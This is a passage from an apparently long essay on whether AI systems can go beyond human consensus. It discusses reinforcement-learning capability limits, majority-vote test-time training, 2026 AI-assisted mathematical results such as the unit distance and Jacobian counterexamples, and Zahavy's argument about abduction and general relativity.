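Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported an early opposing result in *ProRL* (2025), arguing that prolonged training can enable a model to solve problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. Their method trains for more steps on a broad range of tasks, penalizes the model for drifting from a reference version of itself, and periodically resets that reference. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that both sides are right about different stages of training. Early training exploits familiar solutions and may narrow the model's range, while longer training encourages exploration and can widen it.

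In an ordinary language model, an apparently new method may come from the pretraining text. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoids this problem by using invented rules for rewriting strings of letters. For example, "ae" can shrink to "c", and "bc" can shrink to "a". A small model learned from chains of single steps like these, then had to reduce long strings to one target letter. It earned a reward for a properly formatted attempt that ended in the right letter. Each attempt was limited to 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time.

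Reinforcement learning led the model to combine steps in ways it had never practiced in pretraining, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". On the two hardest levels, with 16 problems each, the pretrained model solved none of them in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts worked less well. The model improved faster at first but then stalled, because successful attempts can contain invalid steps and the model copied those too. GRPO also compares successes with failures on the same problem, which discourages steps that are more common in the failures.

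Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on simplifying logic circuits. The model first learned single steps from examples. It then rarely solved circuits that needed shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts at the easiest of four difficulty levels, and 20, 6 and 4 of 40 at the successively harder levels. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a type of shortcut that training had neither demonstrated nor required.

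These results are good evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning only raises the probability of complete solutions the model could already produce. But the problems were hard because of the token limit, and the starting model might have solved many of them with a higher one. The training built shorter procedures from known steps, which is different from discovering a missing step.

Systems that use tools provide another test. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* used 100 questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first, such as one about the nationality of a film's director. Given 64 attempts at each question, the model trained with RL solved five that the base model failed, and failed one that the base model solved. A model trained to imitate expert demonstrations of the same training problems gained three questions and lost seven. These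 numbers are small, and the base model might have solved some of the five in a few hundred more attempts. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports gains on visual and spatial tasks on which the base model produced almost no valid solutions.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in what the models could do before training. *Primitives and Paths* distinguishes between models that have each skill a solution requires and models that sometimes produce the whole solution. In its experiments, small models with all the skills could still fail to improve if no complete solution appeared during training. A modest number of examples that combined the skills made reinforcement learning effective.

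*Select and Improve* (2026) found much the same with chains of algebra problems. After a model had seen two-part examples, reinforcement learning extended its ability to chains of three to five parts. A model that hadn't seen those examples didn't improve, although it could do each part separately. This conflicts with a 2025 study in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had, so it is still unclear exactly when reinforcement learning can do this.

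The form of the reward matters too. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular film quotation. When they rewarded only the complete quotation, a model that started with about a 3.5 percent chance of producing it made no progress for 40 steps and then learned the task, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5 percent never learned it. They argue that partial credit removes this barrier and can teach a model outputs that it initially had almost no chance of producing.

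In the experiment, partial credit measured how close an output was to the target quotation, so someone already had the answer. Partial credit doesn't always require a known answer. FunSearch could reward progress toward larger cap sets without anyone knowing the largest one.

### Changing the training data

Training on new data can raise a limit that training with rewards alone does not. Yue and colleagues found this with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions. The distilled model did better than its base model with both few and many attempts.

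Cai and colleagues used far fewer solutions. In each of three rounds, they chose ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it failed to solve in 256. A teacher provided worked solutions to each round's 20 problems, and the model learned from them before reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 ended 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain therefore depended on help from the teacher.

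In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) went further and removed pretraining. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model from random internal numbers, using only worked solutions to programming problems. It solved 51 percent of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test, on the first attempt. A pretrained model solved at most 8.8 percent before training on the worked solutions and 60.3 percent afterward.

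A low score can reflect a model's training data more than the type of model. But training on new data has its own limits. Models trained only on mathematics did poorly at programming, and vice versa. A model that learns from a teacher's solutions may catch up with the teacher, but that doesn't show it can find anything the teacher didn't know.

### Using the majority answer as a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, but many questions have no answer key. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which uses the model's own most common answer as the key. The model attempts each test question 64 times. Attempts that match the most common answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. After each round of training, the most common answer is recalculated from new attempts.

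This worked well in mathematics. The average success rate of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on the 2024 AIME, and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems. The model's success rate fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On every benchmark in a further comparison, a single attempt by the trained model was more accurate on average than a majority vote of the original model, so the original vote was not a ceiling.

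Zuo and colleagues attribute part of this success to the fact that a wrong majority can still produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose 11 of the 64 attempts agree on one wrong answer, two give the right answer, and the other 51 are wrong in different ways. The vote selects the wrong answer, but those 51 attempts correctly get a reward of zero, so 80 percent of the rewards are correct. At the start of training on the 2024 AIME, the majority answer was right on 37 percent of problems, but 92 percent of the rewards were correct.

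The 92 percent figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because in the example training encourages only the 11 attempts that share a wrong answer. The improvement probably comes mainly from questions where the majority is right. Training on those strengthens ways of reasoning that also help with other questions, and some of the wrong majority answers then change in later rounds. Consistent with this, the trained model improved on benchmarks it had not practiced on.

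Some of the gain may have had little to do with voting. Clay and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that even random rewards can improve Qwen models' mathematics scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because majority rewards also raised the MATH-500 score of Llama-3.1-8B, which belongs to a different model family, from 48.6 to 63.7 percent.

Where the majority is wrong and stays wrong, the same process entrenches the error. In the bog skeleton example, the popular answer of 1,000 years starts at 60 percent and the true answer of 6,000 years starts at 10 percent. If each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer, the model answers 1,000 years 92 percent of the time after three rounds and 99.9 percent after ten. By then the true answer has fallen to about 1 in 6,100, and it takes about 14,000 attempts, instead of 22, to have a 90 percent chance of seeing it. The training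 has therefore also made the true answer harder to find for anyone who later obtains a verifier.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop, in which a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains votes each round. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that majority voting discards all minority answers, even good ones. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes accepting a majority answer only when agreement is strong, because a weak consensus can amplify noise. This filters out narrow majorities but not a mistake that nearly every attempt repeats.

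In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two sources of error in majority voting. With a small sample, a wrong answer may win by chance, and more attempts reduce that risk. More attempts don't help if the model's most probable answer is itself wrong, and Wang and colleagues state that such a bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision. Tools can sometimes provide that supervision. For a calculation, the system can run a program to verify the most common answer.

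### Forecasts of a plateau at human level

A forecast that AI will level off near human performance because its data are human can refer to an imitation ceiling or a capability ceiling, and different evidence would refute each. Felin and Holweg described a capability ceiling in 2024 when they claimed that a language model cannot solve new problems. FunSearch had already used a language model to solve new problems in 2023, though only with the help of a verifier.

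In 2025, Silver and Sutton predicted that progress from imitation alone would level off, and that AI would pass this imitation ceiling by learning from experience. AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication record fits the prediction about experience. The prediction about imitation is harder to check because developers added synthetic data and rewards instead of scaling up imitation alone, so their systems' progress doesn't show where pure imitation would have stopped.

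Developers make similar forecasts on a smaller scale when they decide how long to train a model. *What Broke & Why* reports canceling a long training run because the trained model had solved none of the ten problems that the base model failed. The cancellation relied on a limit measured at 64 attempts as a sign of what more training could achieve. The paper restricts this conclusion to its own training recipe and says it did not try ProRL's.

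Early measurements can understate or overstate what further training will achieve. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment with letters, shortcuts became more common than single steps only after about 12,500 rounds of training, so a forecast from the first few thousand would have missed this change. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, most of the gain came in the first five passes through the data, and the next fifteen mainly reduced the number of problems the model could solve.

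## Mathematical results that went against or beyond expert opinion

Mathematics offers a direct test of the claim that AI cannot go beyond consensus. Mathematicians record their beliefs as conjectures, and a proof or counterexample settles a conjecture regardless of what anyone believes. Early in 2026, Scientific American described AI as "nowhere near being able to solve major open problems" in mathematics. By the end of November, researchers had used AI to disprove two famous conjectures and prove the Riemann hypothesis.

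### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 such pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because nearly every point has four nearest neighbors, and counting neighbors counts each pair twice.

Erdős did better by using a longer distance within the grid. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Any point well inside the grid therefore has 16 others at a distance of √65, reached by moving one step in one direction and eight in the other, or four and seven. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes one unit gives about 8n unit distances instead of 2n. Using 65 × 17 = 1,105 instead of 65 doubles the number of unit distances again, but the distance before shrinking is longer, so the grid has to be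 larger.

With the best choices, the number of unit distances grows like n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero extremely slowly as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does fundamentally better, meaning that for any fixed number δ above zero, every large enough set of n points has fewer than n^(1+δ) unit distances. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3), which is much higher.

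*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which includes separate comments by nine mathematicians, explains why most experts believed Erdős's conjecture. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, writes that Erdős never wavered in his belief, and that decades without a better arrangement of points no doubt encouraged him. Timothy Gowers expected the conjecture to be proved because mathematicians had essentially proved one of its consequences, a related conjecture about how many different distances a set of points must have. OpenAI (2026) adds that mathematicians had proved a version of the conjecture for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. None of this evidence was decisive, since a false conjecture can have true consequences.

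### How an OpenAI model disproved it

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture while OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. The model was a general-purpose reasoning system that OpenAI had not trained specifically for mathematics or connected to a program that searches through proof strategies. According to Alon and colleagues, it produced the argument in a single attempt, and outside mathematicians then checked it. The announcement doesn't describe the model's training, so it is unclear how much the result depended on imitating text and how much on later training on scored attempts.

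The proof treats points in the plane as complex numbers. The points of a square grid are then the Gaussian integers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes split into two factors in this system. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). There are four ways to multiply a factor of 5 by a factor of 13, and rotating each product by quarter turns gives the 16 moves of length √65. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of moves. Erdős therefore got more unit distances by using more primes in the same number system.

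The model instead kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. A number field extends the ordinary fractions with new numbers such as i, and its degree measures how much it adds. The field that contains the Gaussian integers has degree 2. In suitable fields of increasing degree, a fixed prime splits into more and more factors, so a few primes provide more and more moves of length one. The proof uses a theory that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich developed in the 1960s to show that suitable fields exist. The whole numbers of such a field form a grid in a high-dimensional space. The proof takes the points in a limited region of a finer version of this grid and projects them onto a plane.

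An example with invented figures shows why this beats the square grid. Suppose a field of degree f gives 1,000^f points, each with 1.1^f neighbors at distance one. Both numbers grow exponentially with f, so the number of neighbors always equals the number of points raised to the same power, log 1.1 / log 1,000, or about 0.014. That power doesn't shrink as the number of points grows.

The model's proof showed that some fixed δ works for infinitely many values of n, but didn't give its value. The version in Alon and colleagues gives a δ of about 6 × 10^−38. OpenAI reports that Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, raised δ to 0.014, which makes the total exponent 1.014.

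The gain is still small, since n^0.014 reaches 2 only when n is about 3 × 10^21. If C is 1, the extra exponent of Erdős's grid falls to 0.014 only when n has more than 10^30 digits. Nobody could have noticed the advantage of Sawin's version by counting distances in actual sets of points, so the discovery required an argument that covers all sizes.

After verifying the proof, OpenAI tested how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing time.

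### Why people had missed it

Bloom writes that, to find the counterexample, a mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think it worthwhile to extend his grid to other number fields, and know enough of the relevant theory to finish the proof.

Few people met the second condition. Gowers had thought about the problem a little, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. The third condition was also unlikely to be met, according to Sawin, because the natural way to extend Erdős's grid is to pick one other number field and keep adding primes, and this gives exactly Erdős's bound for any field. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from fields of limited degree. He had thought of letting the degree increase, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

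The model's reasoning took a different direction from the experts' efforts. Arul Shankar writes that a significant majority of it was an attempt to construct a counterexample. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model can only follow the majority view in its training text, which overwhelmingly treated the conjecture as probably true. Shankar suggests that the model had some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a predisposition to attempt constructions. One success is not enough to tell these explanations apart. A model that always looked for counterexamples would sometimes prove the experts wrong, though it would waste its effort on true conjectures.

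Gowers writes that if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation. Daniel Litt calls it the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself. Bloom was less impressed once he learned that the result was a counterexample that naturally generalized Erdős's construction. He thinks a proof of the conjecture would probably have taught mathematicians more about geometry.

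Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group of experts like the paper's authors would have found the counterexample if they had spent about as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's solution, though she adds that they had no particular reason to look. If she is right, humans were able to find a result outside their consensus, and the consensus was part of the reason they didn't.

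### The Jacobian conjecture

The second disproof is short enough to check by hand. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one point into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, points that are close enough together go to different places. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that a polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere can always be reversed by another polynomial map. In one dimension the conjecture is true, because a polynomial with a constant, nonzero slope is a straight line.

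On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. John D. Cook's *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) gives the map, which sends the point (x, y, z) to a point with these coordinates:

- **First:** z(1 + xy)³ + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- **Second:** y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- **Third:** 2x − 3x²y − x³z

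For the point (0, 0, −1/4), every term that contains x or y is zero, so the result is (−1/4, 0, 0). For the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The coordinates are then:

- **First:** (13/2)(−1/8) + (9/4)(1/4) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- **Second:** −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- **Third:** 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The map sends both points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send that point back to two different places. Reversing the signs of x and y changes only the signs of the output's second and third coordinates, which are 0 here, so (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also goes to (−1/4, 0, 0).

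The determinant also has to be constant. Near the origin, the map is approximately (z, y, 2x), which has a determinant of −2. Showing that the determinant is −2 everywhere takes a longer calculation, which Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They also derived counterexamples in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional version of the conjecture remains open.

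Experts' earlier opinion of this conjecture is less clear. Cook relays Claude's statement that mathematicians were divided on it, unlike on the Riemann hypothesis. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* (2026) describes a conjecture in general as something that some mathematicians believe. It also recounts a long history of failed proofs, including some by the prominent mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, which suggests that many people hoped the conjecture was true. But in 2017 a mathematics forum user remarked that, for all anyone knew, some smart undergraduate could simply write down a counterexample. The Jacobian result is therefore better evidence that AI can answer a question experts couldn't than that it can overturn a settled opinion.

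### A plain question to Claude

Cook learned about this division of opinion when he asked Claude, a couple of days after Alpöge's announcement, whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before a counterexample was found. Claude replied that the premise was not quite right, because nobody had found a counterexample and the problem was still open.

Claude's reply was default output, and it matched what experts had known until a few days earlier. The discovery was too recent to be in the model's training text. Someone who judged Claude by this answer would have concluded that it had nothing to add on the Jacobian conjecture, although Alpöge had just used a Claude model to disprove it. Finding the map that disproved the conjecture had required sustained work, which the plain question did not prompt.

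The exchange also shows that a model doesn't automatically retain a discovery made with it. The model can report the result later only if someone retrains it on the result, includes the result in the prompt or lets the model look it up. In this case a prompt would have been enough, because the formula and the two points are all that's needed to check the claim.

A model can also do worse on a problem when the prompt implies that the problem is unsolved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two young enthusiasts, tried GPT-5.2 on Erdős problems. They found that it made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they led it to believe that the problems were easier than they were. The observation is informal, but it fits Hubinger and colleagues' account of conditioning, since a text that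 introduces a problem as unsolved seldom continues with a solution.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of the year's results agreed with the experts. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeros of a certain function. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes below x differs from a standard estimate by at most roughly √x. Most mathematicians believed it, but nobody could prove it.

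On November 20, 2026, Alpöge published a proof he had developed with internal Claude models. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that reviewers from two organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library checked its 17 million lines within a day and declared "full confidence" in the proof.

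A model could have answered correctly that the Riemann hypothesis is probably true by repeating what experts thought. Only the proof was new, so the result went beyond consensus by adding knowledge, without contradicting what most experts believed. The unit distance result added knowledge and also contradicted what most experts believed.

Experts were less accurate about how and when the proof would come. In October an OpenAI model had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which limits the error in the estimate to roughly x^(7/8). For the primes below 10^16, this allows an error of around 10^14, compared with about 10^8 under the full hypothesis. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) quotes the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined proving such a result without also proving the full hypothesis. Terence Tao, one of the world's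 leading mathematicians, called the October result the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years, according to TechSpot, and predicted that people and AI together might prove the full hypothesis by 2050. Alpöge announced his proof less than two months after the October result.

The proof has changed mathematicians' knowledge more than their understanding. A version the AI wrote in ordinary language was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge was still working to understand the mathematics behind it.

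### Are these only searches for counterexamples?

Some mathematicians think disproofs like these are weak evidence about AI's wider abilities. In The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* (2026), Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University says the Jacobian result is what he expected AI to be good at, because there are many polynomials and machines can check them more easily than people can. He adds that a counterexample settles the argument without explaining why something is true, as a proof does. In May, Gowers was relieved to learn that OpenAI's model had disproved the unit distance conjecture rather than proved it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, although he didn't claim this had happened.

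Blumberg's point about checking can't mean that a machine tried every possibility. Alpöge's map has three coordinates, each a polynomial in three variables of degree at most seven. Such a polynomial can have 120 terms, so there are 360 coefficients to choose. Even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, which is too narrow a range for this map, there would be about 10^172 maps to check. The search must have been guided toward promising ones. Alpöge may have provided some of that guidance, and Bartosz Naskręcki, another mathematician, cautioned that the result did not come from a one-line prompt. But The Next Web also reports an OpenAI researcher's statement that one of the company's models found essentially the same counterexample on its own.

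On October 6, OpenAI released a larger set of results, in papers on 372 open problems. Leech and colleagues report that most of the results were general proofs and only 78, or 21 percent, were counterexamples. This also contradicts the idea that AI mainly finds counterexamples.

That share comes from one company's release and doesn't show whether AI relies on counterexamples more than people do. But the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, was also settled by a proof.

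This objection was stronger in July 2026. In *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London says that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding text. The quasi-Riemann proof, released less than three months later, was 199 pages long and came with a computer-checkable version.

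The share of counterexamples doesn't measure how often AI contradicts experts. A counterexample contradicts them only if they believed the conjecture, and a proof contradicts them if they expected the statement to be false. To measure this, someone would have to record what experts believed about each problem before it was solved.

### Known methods in new combinations

Another objection is that the methods were already in the literature. Alon and colleagues trace the main ideas of the unit distance proof to several earlier papers and note that mathematicians had used similar sequences of number fields to design codes and pack spheres. They say the new step is applying a known way of counting to fields of ever-increasing degree. Wood criticizes the model's paper for not properly citing closely related work.

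The October results show the same pattern. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer says he found a favorite trick of his own in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with a construction from another field. Leech and colleagues report that even the quasi-Riemann paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

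This objection is largely correct about where the ideas came from, but it doesn't show that an AI can't go beyond human consensus. Experts can know every idea in an argument and still believe the opposite of its conclusion. The unit distance conjecture dates from 1946, and mathematicians had most of the tools to disprove it for decades. A system that combines published ideas into a proof that the experts are wrong has gone beyond their consensus, even if it hasn't invented a new method.

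Recombination is also harder than it sounds because, as Felin argued, most possible combinations are useless. Gowers offers a rough way to measure the difficulty. Suppose an expert needs hints containing k bits, or yes-or-no choices, and then t units of time to finish the proof. Gowers puts the difficulty at about 2^k + t, because someone without the hints might have to try every combination of choices. Ten bits of hints would mean about 1,000 combinations, and 40 bits about a trillion.

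For the unit distance problem, one hint would be to look for a counterexample. That takes only one bit, but Gowers thinks it should count for more because it was so surprising. A later hint, which Sawin suggested, would be to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short, and much shorter than the list for the related conjecture about distinct distances, whose proof introduced several unexpected ideas. By this measure, the model had to make some unlikely choices, but not an astronomical number.

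Felin held that only a theory can pick out the combinations worth trying. The unit distance proof is evidence that a language model can also pick one out. Shankar observes that the model went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. Tsimerman suggests that AI may have an advantage because it can explore difficult constructions for longer without getting overwhelmed. These results are weaker evidence about whether a model can create a new theory, which is a different task from solving a problem someone has already stated.

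### Solutions people had forgotten

AI companies and enthusiasts have sometimes mistaken existing solutions for new ones. An earlier OpenAI announcement about Erdős problems concerned solutions that its model had only found in existing papers. Quanta Magazine reports that on Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto and Price posted what they thought was the first fully autonomous AI solution to an open Erdős problem. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported solving four problems and finding forgotten solutions to nine others.

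Rediscovering a forgotten solution can correct what most people currently believe, but it doesn't produce new knowledge. Rediscovery doesn't explain the unit distance result. The nine mathematicians traced the history of its ideas in detail and found many related results, but no earlier disproof. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, soon built on the result, using related techniques to disprove a version of another well-known conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

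The successes are also a selection from many attempts. OpenAI's 372 problems came from about 4,000 that it gave its model, a rate of about 9 percent, and some of the results cover only special cases. By October 10, the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. In May, a separate Google DeepMind team reported that its system solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Wood warns that people can't tell from a celebrated success how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. A low success rate matters less for judging what AI can reach if someone can reliably check the answers, and 42 percent of the October results came with a complete proof in Lean.

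### Who chose the problems

People chose the problems behind all three results. Erdős posed the unit distance problem, Bloom listed it on his website, and OpenAI selected it for a test. Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge. Buzzard told Roytburg that when people had tried to get machines to pose questions, the results were "either boring or obviously true or obviously false".

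By choosing the unit distance problem, people gave the model a precise question and a definite standard for a correct answer, but not the answer itself. They had always presented the problem together with Erdős's mistaken belief that the conjecture was true. The model still relied on human judgment that the question was important enough for mathematics to investigate.

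## Discovery where no quick check exists

Each of the mathematical results of 2026 came with a proof or an example that people or proof checkers could test. In most subjects, nobody can test an answer so quickly. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 explanations for the spread of a disease, and one of them is right. Without a quick test, a user can pick the explanation the model gives most often, the one raters like best, or the one that fits published views. Each choice depends on human opinion, either directly or through the training text.

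The claim that AI cannot exceed consensus is most plausible when answers can't be checked quickly. The argument is that a model can produce the right answer, but nobody could tell it from the wrong ones. Some researchers go further and argue that a language model would never produce a new kind of explanation.

### Zahavy's argument from general relativity

Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes this further claim in *LLMs can't jump*. The paper starts from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds. Bones from a peat bog can illustrate them. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If peat stains bones brown and these bones lay in peat, then they are brown. Induction infers the rule from many brown bones found in peat. Abduction starts from a surprising result, such as brown bones in a museum drawer, and guesses what would explain it, such as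 a burial in peat. In harder cases, the guess is a new rule.

Zahavy accepts that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction. His case study is general relativity, Albert Einstein's 1915 theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. He argues that neither induction nor deduction could have produced it.

Induction needs a mismatch between predictions and data. Newton's theory of gravity left almost none, so a system that learns by reducing its prediction error would have had hardly any error to reduce. Experiments had shown that all materials fall at the same rate, as the theory assumed, to within about one part in a billion. The only known failure was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan.

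Deduction needs premises, and Einstein's were new. Zahavy thinks a model given those premises could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity. It might even avoid the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but dropped them because they wrongly concluded that the equations didn't reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity.

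The premise Zahavy considers out of reach is the equivalence principle. In 1907 Einstein realized that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed elevator accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of several objects, the floor accelerates toward them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity have the same local effects. Zahavy describes this as manipulative abduction, the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani's term for reasoning by acting on a mental model. Zahavy argues that Einstein could do it because he knew what falling and weight feel like. A language model, in his view, has only other people's words about them, so he calls it "structurally incapable" of this step.

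### What physicists could check in 1915

Zahavy is right that no failed prediction forced Einstein to look for a new theory. But his own account of the history shows that Einstein could test parts of the theory long before anyone ran a new experiment. A week before he completed the equations in November 1915, Einstein announced that they predicted Mercury's drift. In modern notation, the theory adds this angle to each orbit:

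6πGM / (a(1 − e²)c²)

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, a is half the long axis of the orbit, e measures how elongated the orbit is, and c is the speed of light. For Mercury the result is about 0.1035 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds, which matches the drift that Newton's theory left unexplained. Astronomers had all these figures by 1911. A system that proposed thousands of theories of gravity could have used old records to discard nearly all of them in seconds, without asking anyone's opinion.

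This test could not have settled the matter by itself, because in 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall had obtained the same drift by changing the exponent in Newton's law from 2 to about 2.00000016. Hall chose that number to fit Mercury, whereas Einstein's formula has nothing to adjust. Still, Zahavy suspects that an AI looking for the shortest description of the data would modify Newton's theory, because curved geometry complicates a theory before simplifying it.

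The bending of starlight was a more decisive test. General relativity predicts that light passing the edge of the Sun bends by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian figure. Arthur Eddington's team measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919, more than three years after Einstein finished the theory. In the meantime, physicists didn't have to rely on opinion alone, because they could check whether a theory matched Mercury's orbit, whether it agreed with Newton's where Newton's worked, and how many adjustable numbers it needed.

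### A simulated world as the remedy

Zahavy proposes making the jump possible with world models, which generate an environment and let an AI act in it. A video generator shows an apple falling because unsupported objects usually fall in its training videos. Genie, a Google DeepMind system, also lets a user or program act and see the results. Zahavy hopes that a future version will let an AI cut the elevator's cable and see what happens. He adds that such a system may also need strong beliefs about how the world should work, like Kepler's conviction that the Sun belonged at the center, and could test them in simulation.

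A simulated world could help an AI propose explanations, but it would be a poor way to verify new physics. A simulator that learned from ordinary video could show a hammer and a feather hitting the floor of an airless elevator together, but not how far starlight bends near the Sun, because no ordinary video records that effect. If programmers wrote Newton's laws into the simulator, it would give Newton's prediction, which Eddington's team had to test by photographing real stars.

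### Does the jump need a body?

Several replies in 2026 challenged the role that Zahavy gives to physical sensation. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, summarize one by Zheng-Xin, who points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by another route. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory, treated gravity as the effect of a particle called the graviton, and derived the rest largely by deduction. This shows that a physicist can reach the equations without imagining an elevator. But quantum field theory did not exist in 1915, so neither Einstein nor a model given only the texts available to him could have taken this route.

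Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body*, argues that having a body is only one way to reach new hypotheses. Farmer focuses on identity abduction, the guess that two things studied separately are the same. To qualify, a guess must not already be in the prompt, must state exactly how the parts of one thing correspond to the parts of the other, and must have a consequence that someone can check afterward. Farmer argues that diagrams help because different sciences tend to draw the same mathematical structure in similar ways, even when they use different words for it.

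In Farmer's example, a model received a figure from work on gravitational waves. It proposed that the mathematics behind the figure was equivalent to a method astronomers use to map mass from the distortion of galaxy images, then verified the match. If this counts as abduction, this one case refutes the claim that abduction always needs a body. It doesn't show how often models can do this, and Farmer has proposed a benchmark to find out but has not run it. The match could also be checked quickly, using mathematics alone.

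Balani and Panda base their own reply on the example of Max Planck. Classical physics implied that a hot object should radiate infinite energy. In 1900 Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in separate amounts, E = hν, where ν is the radiation's frequency and h is a constant. Balani and Panda argue that Planck changed the rules because the classical error was too large to tolerate, and that he needed no bodily experience to do so. They conclude that a system will give up a rule only if the penalty for keeping it grows with the error. A language model has no such penalty in energy, since it uses as much to compute a wrong answer as a right one.

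Planck's case is evidence against Zahavy's emphasis on the body, but it is weaker evidence for Balani and Panda's theory, because historians of physics generally doubt that the prediction of infinite energy motivated Planck. He was trying to justify a formula that already fitted new measurements.

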